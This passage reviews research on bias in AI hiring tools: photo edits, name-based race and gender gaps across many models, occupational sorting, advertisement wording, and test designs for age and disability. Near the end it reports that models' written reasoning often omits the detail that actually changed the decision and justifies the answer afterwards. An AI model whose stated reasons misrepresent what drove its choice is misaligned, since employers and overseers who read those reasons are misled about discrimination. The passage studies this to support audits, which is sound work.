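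Nine vision-language models compared the pictures in pairs, without CVs, and recommended one candidate from each pair for hiring. The researchers ran the same procedure on hotels, houses and products. In all four tasks, even the first, unrefined edit raised a picture's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points.

The successful edits of people followed a clear pattern:

- business suits, blazers, ties and glasses replaced casual or athletic clothes;
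- offices and city skylines replaced plain backgrounds;
- a head-and-shoulders or waist-up portrait replaced a full-body shot;
- the person smiled and looked at the camera;
- desks, tablets and portfolios appeared in the picture.

When the researchers turned this pattern into written instructions and applied them in one step, the resulting pictures did slightly better than those from the full search. The instructions therefore seem to capture most of what the models were responding to, but they can't show how much each item matters, because the edits changed several things together. *StylisticBias*, a set of about 25,000 generated images, is better suited to measuring this because it has about 50 variations of each of 500 base faces, and each variation changes a single visual attribute.

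Human participants in the hiring task also preferred the refined pictures, choosing them 68–73% of the time and the originals 14–19% of the time, depending on the search method. An employer might defend a preference for business dress, at least for some jobs, but some of the edits replaced traditional clothing with suits or changed the texture of a person's hair. A model that rewards such edits could disadvantage candidates whose clothes or hair reflect their religion or ethnicity, though Cherep and colleagues did not test this.

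The edits also didn't always preserve identity. When Cherep and colleagues asked raters to match each original with its edited version, both raters were wrong for 10 of the 100 people. In those cases, the models may have been choosing what looked like a different person.

### When the model knows the candidates' qualifications

A model that must choose between two candidates without seeing their CVs can only judge by their faces. Lehr and colleagues also told the models to rely on their instincts when uncertain. Their results still show a preference, since a model without one would pick each face equally often. But the preference could disappear once the model has something relevant to read.

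Models can refuse to judge people by their faces, however. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) showed two models pairs of faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay. One model refused in 92% of cases and the other in 91%. Lehr and colleagues tested different models, but one of them, GPT-4o, also refuses some questions of this kind. They had to drop the questions it wouldn't answer from an experiment on untrustworthy-looking faces. It did answer when they asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme, and it picked the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time. The models' readiness to choose a university president from a photograph is therefore itself a finding, though it doesn't show how much the face would count beside a CV.

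In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight models 1,505 photographs of real faces, one at a time, with 21 multiple-choice questions about hiring. Fifteen of the questions supply relevant evidence. For example, one states that the person has enough experience and qualifications for a job and asks whether to offer an interview. The other six ask for something a face can't show, such as whether the person is a pilot or a flight attendant, and include "cannot tell" as an answer.

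Four of the models, all open-weight, gave the correct answer 95% to 98.5% of the time. Even if all their mistakes were on the questions that supplied evidence, they would still have followed that evidence at least 93% of the time. Llama 3.2 Vision was correct only 54% of the time. It almost never abstained, but this can't explain all its errors. Even if it got all six unanswerable questions wrong every time, it would still have failed about a quarter of the time when the question supplied the evidence.

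GPT-5.2 scored 67%, probably for a different reason. It rarely guessed a person's role from a face, so most of its errors must have been on the questions that included evidence. It may have declined to judge someone in a photograph even when the person was qualified according to the text, and *FairLens* counts an answer outside the listed options as an error. If so, its low score is due more to caution than to prejudice.

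Differences between groups were small in percentage points. Averaged over the models, the rate of unfavourable answers about hiring differed by 2.2 points between men and women, 1.9 points between the most and least affected races, and 1.6 points between age groups. But unfavourable answers were rare, and Qwen2.5-VL gave them about four times as often for men as for women (3.5% and 0.8%). Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and some of these gaps could be due to chance.

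These results suggest that clear evidence of a candidate's qualifications outweighs the face in the better models. They don't show that the face stops mattering in close decisions. Calling the candidate qualified in the question nearly determines the answer, and a weak preference can easily go undetected in a yes-or-no question about one person. *FairLens* compares only sexes, races and age groups, so it can't detect a preference for competent-looking or attractive faces within a group.

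### Résumés with a picture attached

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Context*, tested less clear-cut cases. They wrote résumés of medium and low quality for three jobs at a technology startup and removed names and other personal details. Models rated each applicant on ten questions about competence, first from the résumé alone and then with extra material, such as a generated social media picture. Each applicant's pictures showed the same face in different scenes, so they tested the effect of the setting, not of attractiveness.

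The pictures changed the ratings even though the models also had a résumé to read. GPT-4o's total over the ten questions rose by 1.9 points when the picture showed the applicant in an office and fell by 0.2 when it showed the applicant cooking. The difference of about 2.2 points between the two pictures is the best measure of the setting's effect, because adding a picture can itself change the scores. With LLaVA-OneVision 72B, every picture raised the total, by 3.5 to 5.7 points, so most of the increase did not depend on the setting. Written descriptions of hobbies influenced GPT-4o less, never moving its total by more than a point.

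Kim and colleagues call this a halo effect, which is a tendency for a general good impression to raise ratings of unrelated qualities. Their definition is unusually strict and requires the model's stated reasons to explain the change in its score. They split the reasons into $N$ clauses and measured the similarity $s_{ij}$ between clause $i$ and part $j$ of the résumé. The irrelevance of the reasons is then

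$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\max_j s_{ij}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 if every clause closely matches something in the résumé. A change in score counts as a halo effect only if the change in $I$ accounts for it statistically and the picture has no significant effect beyond that.

Under this rule, a model shows no halo effect if it raises a score because of a picture but justifies the score entirely from the résumé. Raising a score this way is what this report means by implicit bias. The office picture raised GPT-4o-mini's total by 2.5 points, more than it raised GPT-4o's, but only GPT-4o's increase counted as a halo effect. Testers should therefore look at the score changes first and consider the reasons separately.

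Video backgrounds mattered less. Kim and colleagues generated silent five-second clips of a white man in a remote interview, set in a café, a house or an office. For each of the seven models they tested, the totals for the three backgrounds were within 0.8 points of each other. Real interviews also include speech and movement, which could add to the effect of the background or mask it.

### Measuring how much a face is worth

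None of these studies attaches Lehr and colleagues' faces to competing CVs, so they don't show how many qualifications a competent-looking face can outweigh. A tester could find out by giving the model two candidates with equal CVs and faces 4 standard deviations apart in apparent competence, then removing required qualifications one at a time from the competent-looking candidate. The face outweighs as many qualifications as the tester can remove while the model still prefers that candidate. The tester should also swap the faces between the CVs, show each pair in both orders and allow ties. Running the same CVs without photographs would show how the model ranks them on content alone.

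The results from photographs may not apply to written descriptions of appearance. A model that summarises or scores an interviewer's notes might encounter remarks about a candidate's weight, height, hair or tattoos. Words can isolate a trait better than an edited photograph, since adding "has visible tattoos on both forearms" leaves the face and clothes unchanged. But the remark also shows that the interviewer thought the tattoos worth mentioning. The comparison version of the notes should include an equally personal but neutral remark, such as "wears a watch on the left wrist", and a third version should leave out appearance.

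## What models do with gender, race, age and disability

Results on gender and race differ in the direction of the bias as well as its size. Some studies find that models favour white candidates or men, others that they favour Black candidates or women. Some results differ even for the same model, so differences in study design must explain part of the conflict.

### Matching texts and scoring résumés

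One of the best-known results comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), who tested embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its developers train it to give related texts similar vectors. To screen applicants, a program computes a vector $j$ for the job description and a vector $r$ for each résumé, then ranks the résumés by their cosine similarity to the job:

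$$\cos(j, r) = \frac{j \cdot r}{\lVert j \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}.$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The name is part of the résumé's text, so changing the name changes $r$ slightly and can move the résumé up or down the ranking.

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models on more than 500 public résumés and nine occupations. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men did worst. The 85% measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. It is also weak evidence about models that read a CV and answer questions about it, because an embedding model only measures how closely two texts match.

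In the experiment that VoxDev summarises, An and colleagues (2025) tested five models that answer questions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly drawn work experience, education and skills, and gave each one a name that suggested a race and a sex. The models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Each résumé had only one name, so the comparison relies on random assignment rather than on scoring the same résumé under different names.

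The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores relative to those of white men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.22 | 0 |
| Black | +0.38 | −0.30 |

The effect of race depended on sex, a pattern researchers call intersectional. Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, but Black women scored 0.16 points above white women. With the sexes combined, Black applicants were only 0.07 points behind, so a tester who compared races alone could easily have missed the penalty for Black men.

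All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. The preference for women appeared both in jobs held mostly by men and in jobs held mostly by women. If an employer passed every applicant who scored at least 80 points, about 35% of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference would make a Black woman 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a white man, and a white woman 1.4 percentage points more likely.

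In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women, but in their study the models slightly favoured non-white candidates too. They suspect post-training is the cause, because developers use it partly to correct bias.

### Older and newer models

The largest comparison of model generations is the pass-or-fail audit by Gao and colleagues. They took 6,007 advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies and made four matched pairs of profiles for each, with a white-sounding name on one profile and a Black-sounding name on the other. After they dropped incomplete cases, 24,024 pairs remained. They tested 14 models from eight developers on every profile. For gender, they tested 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs in which a man and a woman had the same race and qualifications.

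The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model passed more white applicants or more men, and an asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Applicants passed in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
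| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40* | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |
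| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants and men. None of the later models did so to a significant degree. Nine of the 13 favoured Black applicants, and ten of the 12 tested for gender favoured women. The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models.

This is good evidence that newer models rarely penalise Black-sounding names in a test of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about how model generations differ, because the only older model tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have differed from other 2023 models as much as from later ones.

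Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first left the bias of the training text in place, then overcorrected it, and have since moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants. Meta's two models came out only a few months apart, but the small one has a gap of 3 points and the large one has almost none.

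The paper also reports that models favouring Black applicants tend to favour women, and suggests that post-training may have caused both preferences. The correlation calculated from the published gaps is 0.31 across the 13 models but −0.07 without GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the later models show no such link. Testing the role of post-training requires comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model.

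GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same instructions and type of profile. Something else in the setup may have changed between the tests, which is another reason not to compare a model's race gap too closely with its gender gap.

Most of the gaps easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed about 22% of men and 28% of women, a selection ratio of 0.79. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed nearly everyone, so its ratio for race is 0.98 even though it rejected about 10% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. All of these figures come from models that answered with one word, and Gao and colleagues switched off the GPT-5 family's ability to reason before answering. An employer who leaves it on could get different results.

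### Gaps that cancel out across occupations

An average over many jobs can hide a tendency to favour men for some jobs and women for others. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, looked for this tendency using 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal. They showed six small open-weight models one advertisement at a time and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". They described the two as equally qualified and provided no CVs. They then reversed the order of the two candidates.

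| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Averaged over both candidate orders, only two of the six models, Qwen and Llama 3.1, favour men, although the paper's abstract says that most of them tend to. Three models favour women. Ministral chose almost entirely by position, so a test using only the original order would have made it look the most biased against women.

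Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi studied Llama 3.1 most closely, because the order of the candidates barely affected how often it chose the woman overall. It chose the woman for 31% of jobs in construction and extraction but 50% of those in personal care. Across broad occupational groups, its choices correlated strongly (0.84) with those of Indian employers who openly state a gender preference. Only about 2% of the advertisements stated one, and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded them.

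They measured the sorting with the dissimilarity index:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\left|\frac{w_o}{W} - \frac{m_o}{M}\right|.$$

Here $w_o$ and $m_o$ are the numbers of advertisements in occupation $o$ for which the model picks the woman and the man, and $W$ and $M$ are the totals over all occupations. $D$ is 0 if the model spreads its choices of women across occupations in the same way as its choices of men, and 1 if it picks only women or only men within each occupation.

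The researchers then moved each model's decision threshold until it picked women for exactly half of the jobs. Such a model would pass an audit of its overall selection rate, yet $D$ still ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma. Five of the six models also picked women for lower-paid jobs. Advertised pay was about 9% lower in the jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women than in those for which it chose men, and for Ministral the difference was about 57%.

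*Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, found similar sorting when models read résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations in the American labour market, 35,280 in total, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries.

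The average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some occupations held mostly by men and at an advantage in some held mostly by women. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, reports in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of experts' comments, that scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. He adds that where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen. He puts the average gap in suggested pay at 1.6%, or $79 a month on a salary of $5,000.

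If a model favors men for electrician jobs, its preference for women in other occupations doesn't help the women who apply to an employer that hires only electricians. Carrasco Farré therefore argues for auditing each occupation separately, which requires a large sample. With 60 résumés for an occupation, half of them for each sex, the 95% confidence interval around a gap in pass rates can extend 25 percentage points either way. The researchers could detect a gap of 4.8 points because they pooled similar occupations and several models. An employer who tests one model for one job needs thousands of résumés, or matched pairs that remove most of the variation.

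The generated résumés also contained clues to the assigned gender. After the researchers removed direct references to it, a classifier still identified the gender correctly 81% of the time. Applicants who use a model to write their résumés may therefore reveal their gender through the wording, even if the employer hides their names.

### How the wording of the advertisement changes the gap

The style of a job description can change which group a model rates higher. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the job advertisement instead of the résumé. They used six open-weight models small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model acted as a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's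 gender or race and no other background.

For gender, 20 advertisements used competitive wording, such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 used cooperative wording, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The models slightly favoured men under the competitive wording, where men averaged 6.85 and women 6.72, and slightly favoured women under the cooperative wording, where women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11.

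The change in wording had a significant effect on women's scores and no significant effect on men's. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report no direct test of the difference between these effects, so the result doesn't establish that the wording affected women more than men. The jobs also differed, with titles such as "Regional Director" in the competitive advertisements and "Patient Care Coordinator" in the cooperative ones. Hiding the titles left most of the effect in place, but the descriptions were still for different kinds of work, so the models may have been reacting to the occupation as well as the style.

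The test for race is cleaner because the two advertisements in each of its 20 pairs had the same job title. One version had inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which sociologists have linked to the exclusion of minorities in elite firms.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
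|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

The drop for non-white candidates is mostly the loss of an advantage, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it as a penalty. White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. Black candidates averaged 1.29 points more than white candidates with the inclusive advertisements and 0.09 more with the others. Mistral was an exception, rating non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the advertisement asked for cultural fit.

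These effects are probably much larger than an employer would see. The prompt contained no work history, so the model had little except race or gender to distinguish candidates. An agent recommending a job also has to guess whether the candidate would like it, and might reasonably suggest an employer that welcomes minorities to someone from a minority. A recruiter choosing among applicants does not have that reason to consider minority status. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test with the employer's real advertisements, including any standard paragraph about equal opportunities.

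### Age and disability

Age and disability have received much less attention in these audits, partly because they are hard to vary alone. Gao and colleagues, for instance, kept age the same within every pair. Changing it would have meant changing the candidate's history, because

$$\text{age} = \text{age on leaving education} + \text{years in work} + \text{years out of work}.$$

A tester who makes a candidate 20 years older has to decide how the candidate spent those years. Twenty more years of relevant work make the older candidate better qualified, and 20 years out of work leave a gap that an employer may fairly ask about. *Minimal But Conditional* encountered this problem.

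An old-fashioned name can suggest age without changing a candidate's experience, but it is a weak cue. A better approach is to give the older candidate a first career in an unrelated field, followed by the same recent experience as the younger one. The tester can add a third candidate who is young and changed fields after two years, to check whether the model rates career changers lower in general. Testing several ages is also useful, because a model might favour people in their forties over both younger and older applicants, which a comparison of 30-year-olds with 60-year-olds would miss.

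Yashwant and colleagues found a tiny score increase for an older woman with a disability. This is weak evidence about disability itself, because a penalty for disability could have offset an advantage for women. Separating the effects of the three attributes requires eight versions of the résumé, one for each combination of sex, age and disability.

Applicants usually disclose a disability through a specific detail, such as a scholarship, a support group or a request for an adjustment at the interview. Each of these details introduces its own confound. A scholarship for disabled students is also an academic award, so the comparison résumé needs an equally competitive award unrelated to disability. A sign language interpreter is an expense for the employer, and the model might react to that instead of to deafness. Conditions also need separate tests, since a model that treats wheelchair users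 well may still mark down someone who mentions depression.

Age is central to the lawsuit against Workday. More than 15,000 job seekers have joined the age-discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny, though Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. The number of claimants doesn't show how the software treats age. Measuring that requires either a test using applications that differ only in age or the selection rates of real applicants by age.

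### Which differences in design explain the disagreements

| Study | Models | Cue | Format | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding models | Name | Similarity of résumé to job | White names ahead in 85% of comparisons |
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | Five, from 2023–24 | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | GPT-3.5 Turbo: women +0.45; Black men −0.30 against white men |
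| Gao and colleagues | Fourteen, from 2023–26 | Name | Pass or fail | From 2.1 points for white to 3.0 for Black applicants; from 1.9 for men to 5.8 for women |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Six small open-weight | "Mr." or "Ms." | Forced choice, no CV | Women chosen 18–93% of the time over both orders |
| *Automating inequality?* | Six | Stated gender or name | Screening of generated résumés | Near zero on average; women −4.8 points where they are under 10% of workers |
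| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Six small open-weight | Label | Score from 1 to 10, no CV | Women from −0.13 to +0.42 against men; Black candidates from +0.09 to +1.29 against white |
| Yashwant and colleagues | One ranking system | Description of the candidate | Match score from 0 to 1 | Older woman with a disability +0.007 |

The most likely reason Wilson and Caliskan's result for race differs from most later ones is the type of model. They tested embedding models, which rank texts by similarity, while the later studies mostly tested post-trained models that answer questions. None of these studies ran the same résumés through both types, so differences in the résumés and names may also have contributed.

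An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favours women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favours men, so the model's generation can't explain the difference. Different thresholds for success may explain part of it. The model accepted 91% of applicants in the pass-or-fail test, so a name could affect the outcome only for the weakest. The 80-point cut-off accepts 35%, so a name there affects the outcome for fairly strong applicants. A model could favour men among weak candidates and women among strong ones. The two teams also used different résumés and instructions, and may have used different versions of the model. Asking one version for both a score and a decision on the same résumés would show whether the answer format is responsible.

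Llama 3.1 8B's results also conflict in this way. It passed slightly more women than men in Gao and colleagues' audit but chose the woman only 41% of the time for Indian jobs. The main reason is probably that the test with Indian jobs included no CVs. A model that knows only the job and the candidates' titles can rely only on its associations between the job and each sex, and a forced choice magnifies the effect of even a weak association. The models Rozado tested also had to choose one candidate, but they were given CVs, and all of them favoured women.

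Instructions can change the result just as much. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to act as someone highly open to new experiences, it chose the woman 95% of the time. When they told it to act as a disagreeable person, it refused to choose for 64% of the jobs and picked the woman in 11% of the rest. Recruiters are unlikely to put a personality profile in a prompt, but many prompts assign the model a role.

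Some studies find no gap because their résumés vary too much. Gao and colleagues criticize a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues for this. The study detected no bias by race or gender, but it used real résumés that differed in education, experience and skills, and such differences can hide the effect of a name.

Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies contradicted one another because the gender gap runs in opposite directions in different occupations. This could account for disagreements between studies that covered different jobs, since a study with many building trades would tend to find a bias against women and one with many care jobs a bias in their favour. It doesn't explain the results of An and colleagues, whose models favoured women in both kinds of job. Their résumés had randomly assigned content, while those in *Automating inequality?* were written by models that knew the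 applicant's gender. But *Automating inequality?* was designed to separate the effect of the wording from that of the later evaluation. It remains unclear why the favoured gender depended on occupation in one study and not in the other.

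## Comparing what a model says with whom it picks

A test for implicit bias needs a model's stated preference and its reasons as well as its choices. An employer testing a model that shortlists nurses could compare all three as follows:

1. Ask, in new conversations, whether sex should count between equally qualified nurses, whether the model favours either sex, and how many women it would pick in 100 such pairs.
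2. Run the matched pairs in both orders, without mentioning these questions.
3. Run the same pairs again and ask for reasons, before the choice in half of them and after it in the rest.
4. Compare the answers, the choices and the reasons.

The prediction in the first step is especially useful because it can be checked against the model's choices. If the model predicts that it will pick 50 women but picks 60, with a confidence interval from 54 to 66, its prediction is wrong because 50 falls outside the interval. The separate conversations matter because a model that has just written that sex should not count may then make choices more consistent with that statement. Asking for reasons can also change the choice, so the second step collects choices without reasons as a baseline.

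Everything else should stay the same, including the exact model version, the role in the instructions, the job, the candidates and the reasoning setting. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) measured how stereotyped four companies' models were with and without step-by-step reasoning. For Anthropic they switched reasoning on and off in one model, but for OpenAI they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, so the large drop in stereotyping they found there could come from other differences between the two models.

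Testers need to count refusals separately at every step. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, first estimate how often a model gives a usable answer, then analyse only the usable answers. A tester can also calculate how much the refusals could change the result. Suppose the model answers 360 of 400 requests and picks the woman in 216 of them, or 60%. Her share of all 400 could range from 54%, if the model would have picked the man in all 40 refused requests, to 64%, if it would have picked the woman in all of them.

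A tie, unlike a refusal, is a judgement about the candidates, and it is consistent with a statement that sex should not count. A test works best with one run that allows ties and another that forbids them. If the model declares ties in 300 of 400 requests and picks the woman in 60 of the other 100, it has a preference for women, but the preference seldom affects the outcome because the model picks a candidate in only a quarter of requests.

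| Should sex count? | Choices | Reasons | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | Leave out sex | No bias found |
| No | Favour women | Leave out sex | Implicit bias |
| No | Favour women | Mention sex | Open preference that breaks the stated norm |
| Yes | Favour women | Mention sex | Explicit preference |
| Yes | Equal | Either | Stated preference that the choices don't follow |

A third version of each profile, with no cue to the candidate's sex, can show whether stating it changes the answers even when men and women do equally well. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers with and without race and gender information. Adding this information moved GPT-4.1's answers up or down by 3.85 logits on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. Part of this shift may be a reaction to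 the changed wording, but the answers were also systematically more positive for some groups.

### Word associations and paired decisions

Bai and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind. They tested eight post-trained models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes that psychologists had already studied in people. Nine of the stereotypes were about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, which included age and disability.

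Bai and colleagues first gave GPT-4 existing tests of bias, and it did almost perfectly. It correctly declined to guess on 98% of the BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer. Across 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, it said "yes" for 89–91% of people, whichever race the question stated.

Their own first test asks for word associations. The prompt gives the model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of words, half about work ("salary", "office") and half about home ("wedding", "children"). The model has to write one of the names after each word. The bias score is

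$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{Ben, work})}{N(\text{Ben})} + \frac{N(\text{Julia, home})}{N(\text{Julia})} - 1,$$

where $N(\text{Ben})$ is the number of words that get Ben's name and $N(\text{Ben, work})$ is the number of those that are about work. A score of 1 means that the model followed the stereotype for every word, 0 means no leaning and −1 means that it always did the opposite. The average over all models and stereotypes was 0.24, and GPT-4 scored 0.39.

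In the second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each one of two roles. In one version, Ben and Julia are a married couple who will lead workshops on management and on weddings. In another, a Black candidate and a white candidate will apply for jobs as a secretary and an executive. Without bias, half of the assignments would follow the stereotype, but on average 65% did. GPT-4 assigned Ben the management workshop in 86% of trials and the Black candidate the secretary job in 84%.

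GPT-4 looked much fairer when it considered one person at a time. It approved Julia to lead the management workshop 94% of the time and approved the Black candidate for the executive job every time. As in other pass-or-fail tests, the model could approve everybody, whereas in the paired task giving one person the better role meant denying it to the other. The remaining bias appeared mainly in the less attractive roles. GPT-4 always approved Julia for the workshop on home life, but approved Ben only 69% of the time.

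These results show that a model can pass a standard benchmark and still follow stereotypes in another task. They are weaker evidence about how models select real candidates, partly because the model writes the two people's profiles, so they are not a matched pair. If it describes Julia as a keen party planner, giving her the wedding workshop follows from the profile, and the bias entered when the model wrote that profile.

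The direction of the bias can also depend on the prompt's wording. Bai and colleagues tried three versions of the decision prompts, with 50 trials each. Claude 3 Sonnet gave the Black candidate the worse role in 82% of trials with two of the versions and in 28% with the third. Claude 3 Opus did so in 42% and 46% of trials with those two versions and in 88% with the third.

Word associations were also a poor guide to which stereotypes would affect decisions. Names typical of Black Americans had an average association score of about zero (−0.03), yet 72% of the decisions about them followed the stereotype. Skin tone had an average score of 0.78, but only 54% of decisions followed the stereotype. Across all 21 stereotypes, the correlation between the average association score and the average share of decisions that followed the stereotype was about −0.1, although some averages cover fewer models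 than others because of refusals.

Bai and colleagues report that the odds of a discriminatory decision by GPT-4 were 2.7 times as high when its response showed a complete stereotyped association as when it showed none. But they put both tasks in one prompt, with the word-association task first. A model that has just written "Ben" after "management" may simply follow the same pattern in its decision.

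Their evidence on whether GPT-4 can recognise its own bias is weak too. They had it review its responses, and it flagged almost none, but the review covered categories such as harassment, hate and self-harm. A polite recommendation that Julia lead the wedding workshop doesn't fit any of these categories. *Could you be wrong* (2025) notes that the word test also asks only for word pairs, so the model has no chance to comment.

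### Earlier evidence from dialects and internal representations

Two earlier studies had already looked for preferences that models would not state. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, read them from the vectors of numbers with which a model represents each word internally. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on harmless comparisons such as which of two numbers is larger. For words $a$ and $b$ with vectors $h_a$ and $h_b$, the probe estimates

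$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h_a-h_b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$. They then applied the same weights to nationalities and religions. In a Mistral model, the probe indicated a preference for Europe over Africa and for Christianity over Judaism, although the model declined to answer such questions.

This is evidence that the model represents the words differently, though a probe trained to find the larger number might respond to size or to how common a word is. A tester would still have to check whether the model follows the same ranking when it chooses between people.

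In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to candidate selection. They showed models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked them to describe each writer and suggest a suitable job. The models linked the African American English texts to more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. When asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved these descriptions but had not removed the models' bias against the dialect.

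Dialect also suggests class and education, so a model may not be reacting to race alone. A model may also fail to understand the dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applies the word test of Bai and colleagues to an urban dialect in the Netherlands, and first has the models paraphrase each word to check that they understand it.

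### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might read it to check how they decide. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reasoning mentions the details that change the decision. One language model suggests details that might matter and writes two versions of each application, with the detail present in one and absent or reversed in the other. The model under test reasons about each version separately and answers "yes" or "no".

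The researchers then look at the flipped pairs, in which the two answers differ. They count a detail as an unstated bias if it meets two conditions. First, the flips must go significantly more often in one direction than the other, by McNemar's test with a correction for the number of details. Second, the reasoning may cite the detail as a reason for the decision in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

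The hiring test used 1,336 résumés and seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five of the models had an unstated preference for women, and five had an unstated preference for candidates whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description had no language requirement.

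An example from the loan test shows how a model's reasoning can change to fit its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the other, which had the same debts and income, saying good credit outweighed them. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor. Each sounds reasonable, so anyone who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

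In an earlier study of the same résumés, Karvonen and Marks (2025) also found bias that the models' explanations did not mention. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of women and Black candidates. They found no sign in more than 1,000 written explanations from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 that race or gender had influenced the decisions.

A likely explanation is that deciding whether to interview someone takes little computation, so the model may reach an answer before it writes anything. The text then justifies the answer instead of producing it. It is harder to say whether the models are suppressing mention of race. Developers train them to avoid reasoning openly about race, but may have little commercial reason to remove a slight preference for minority candidates. If so, the preference and the failure to mention race could be separate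 results of training.

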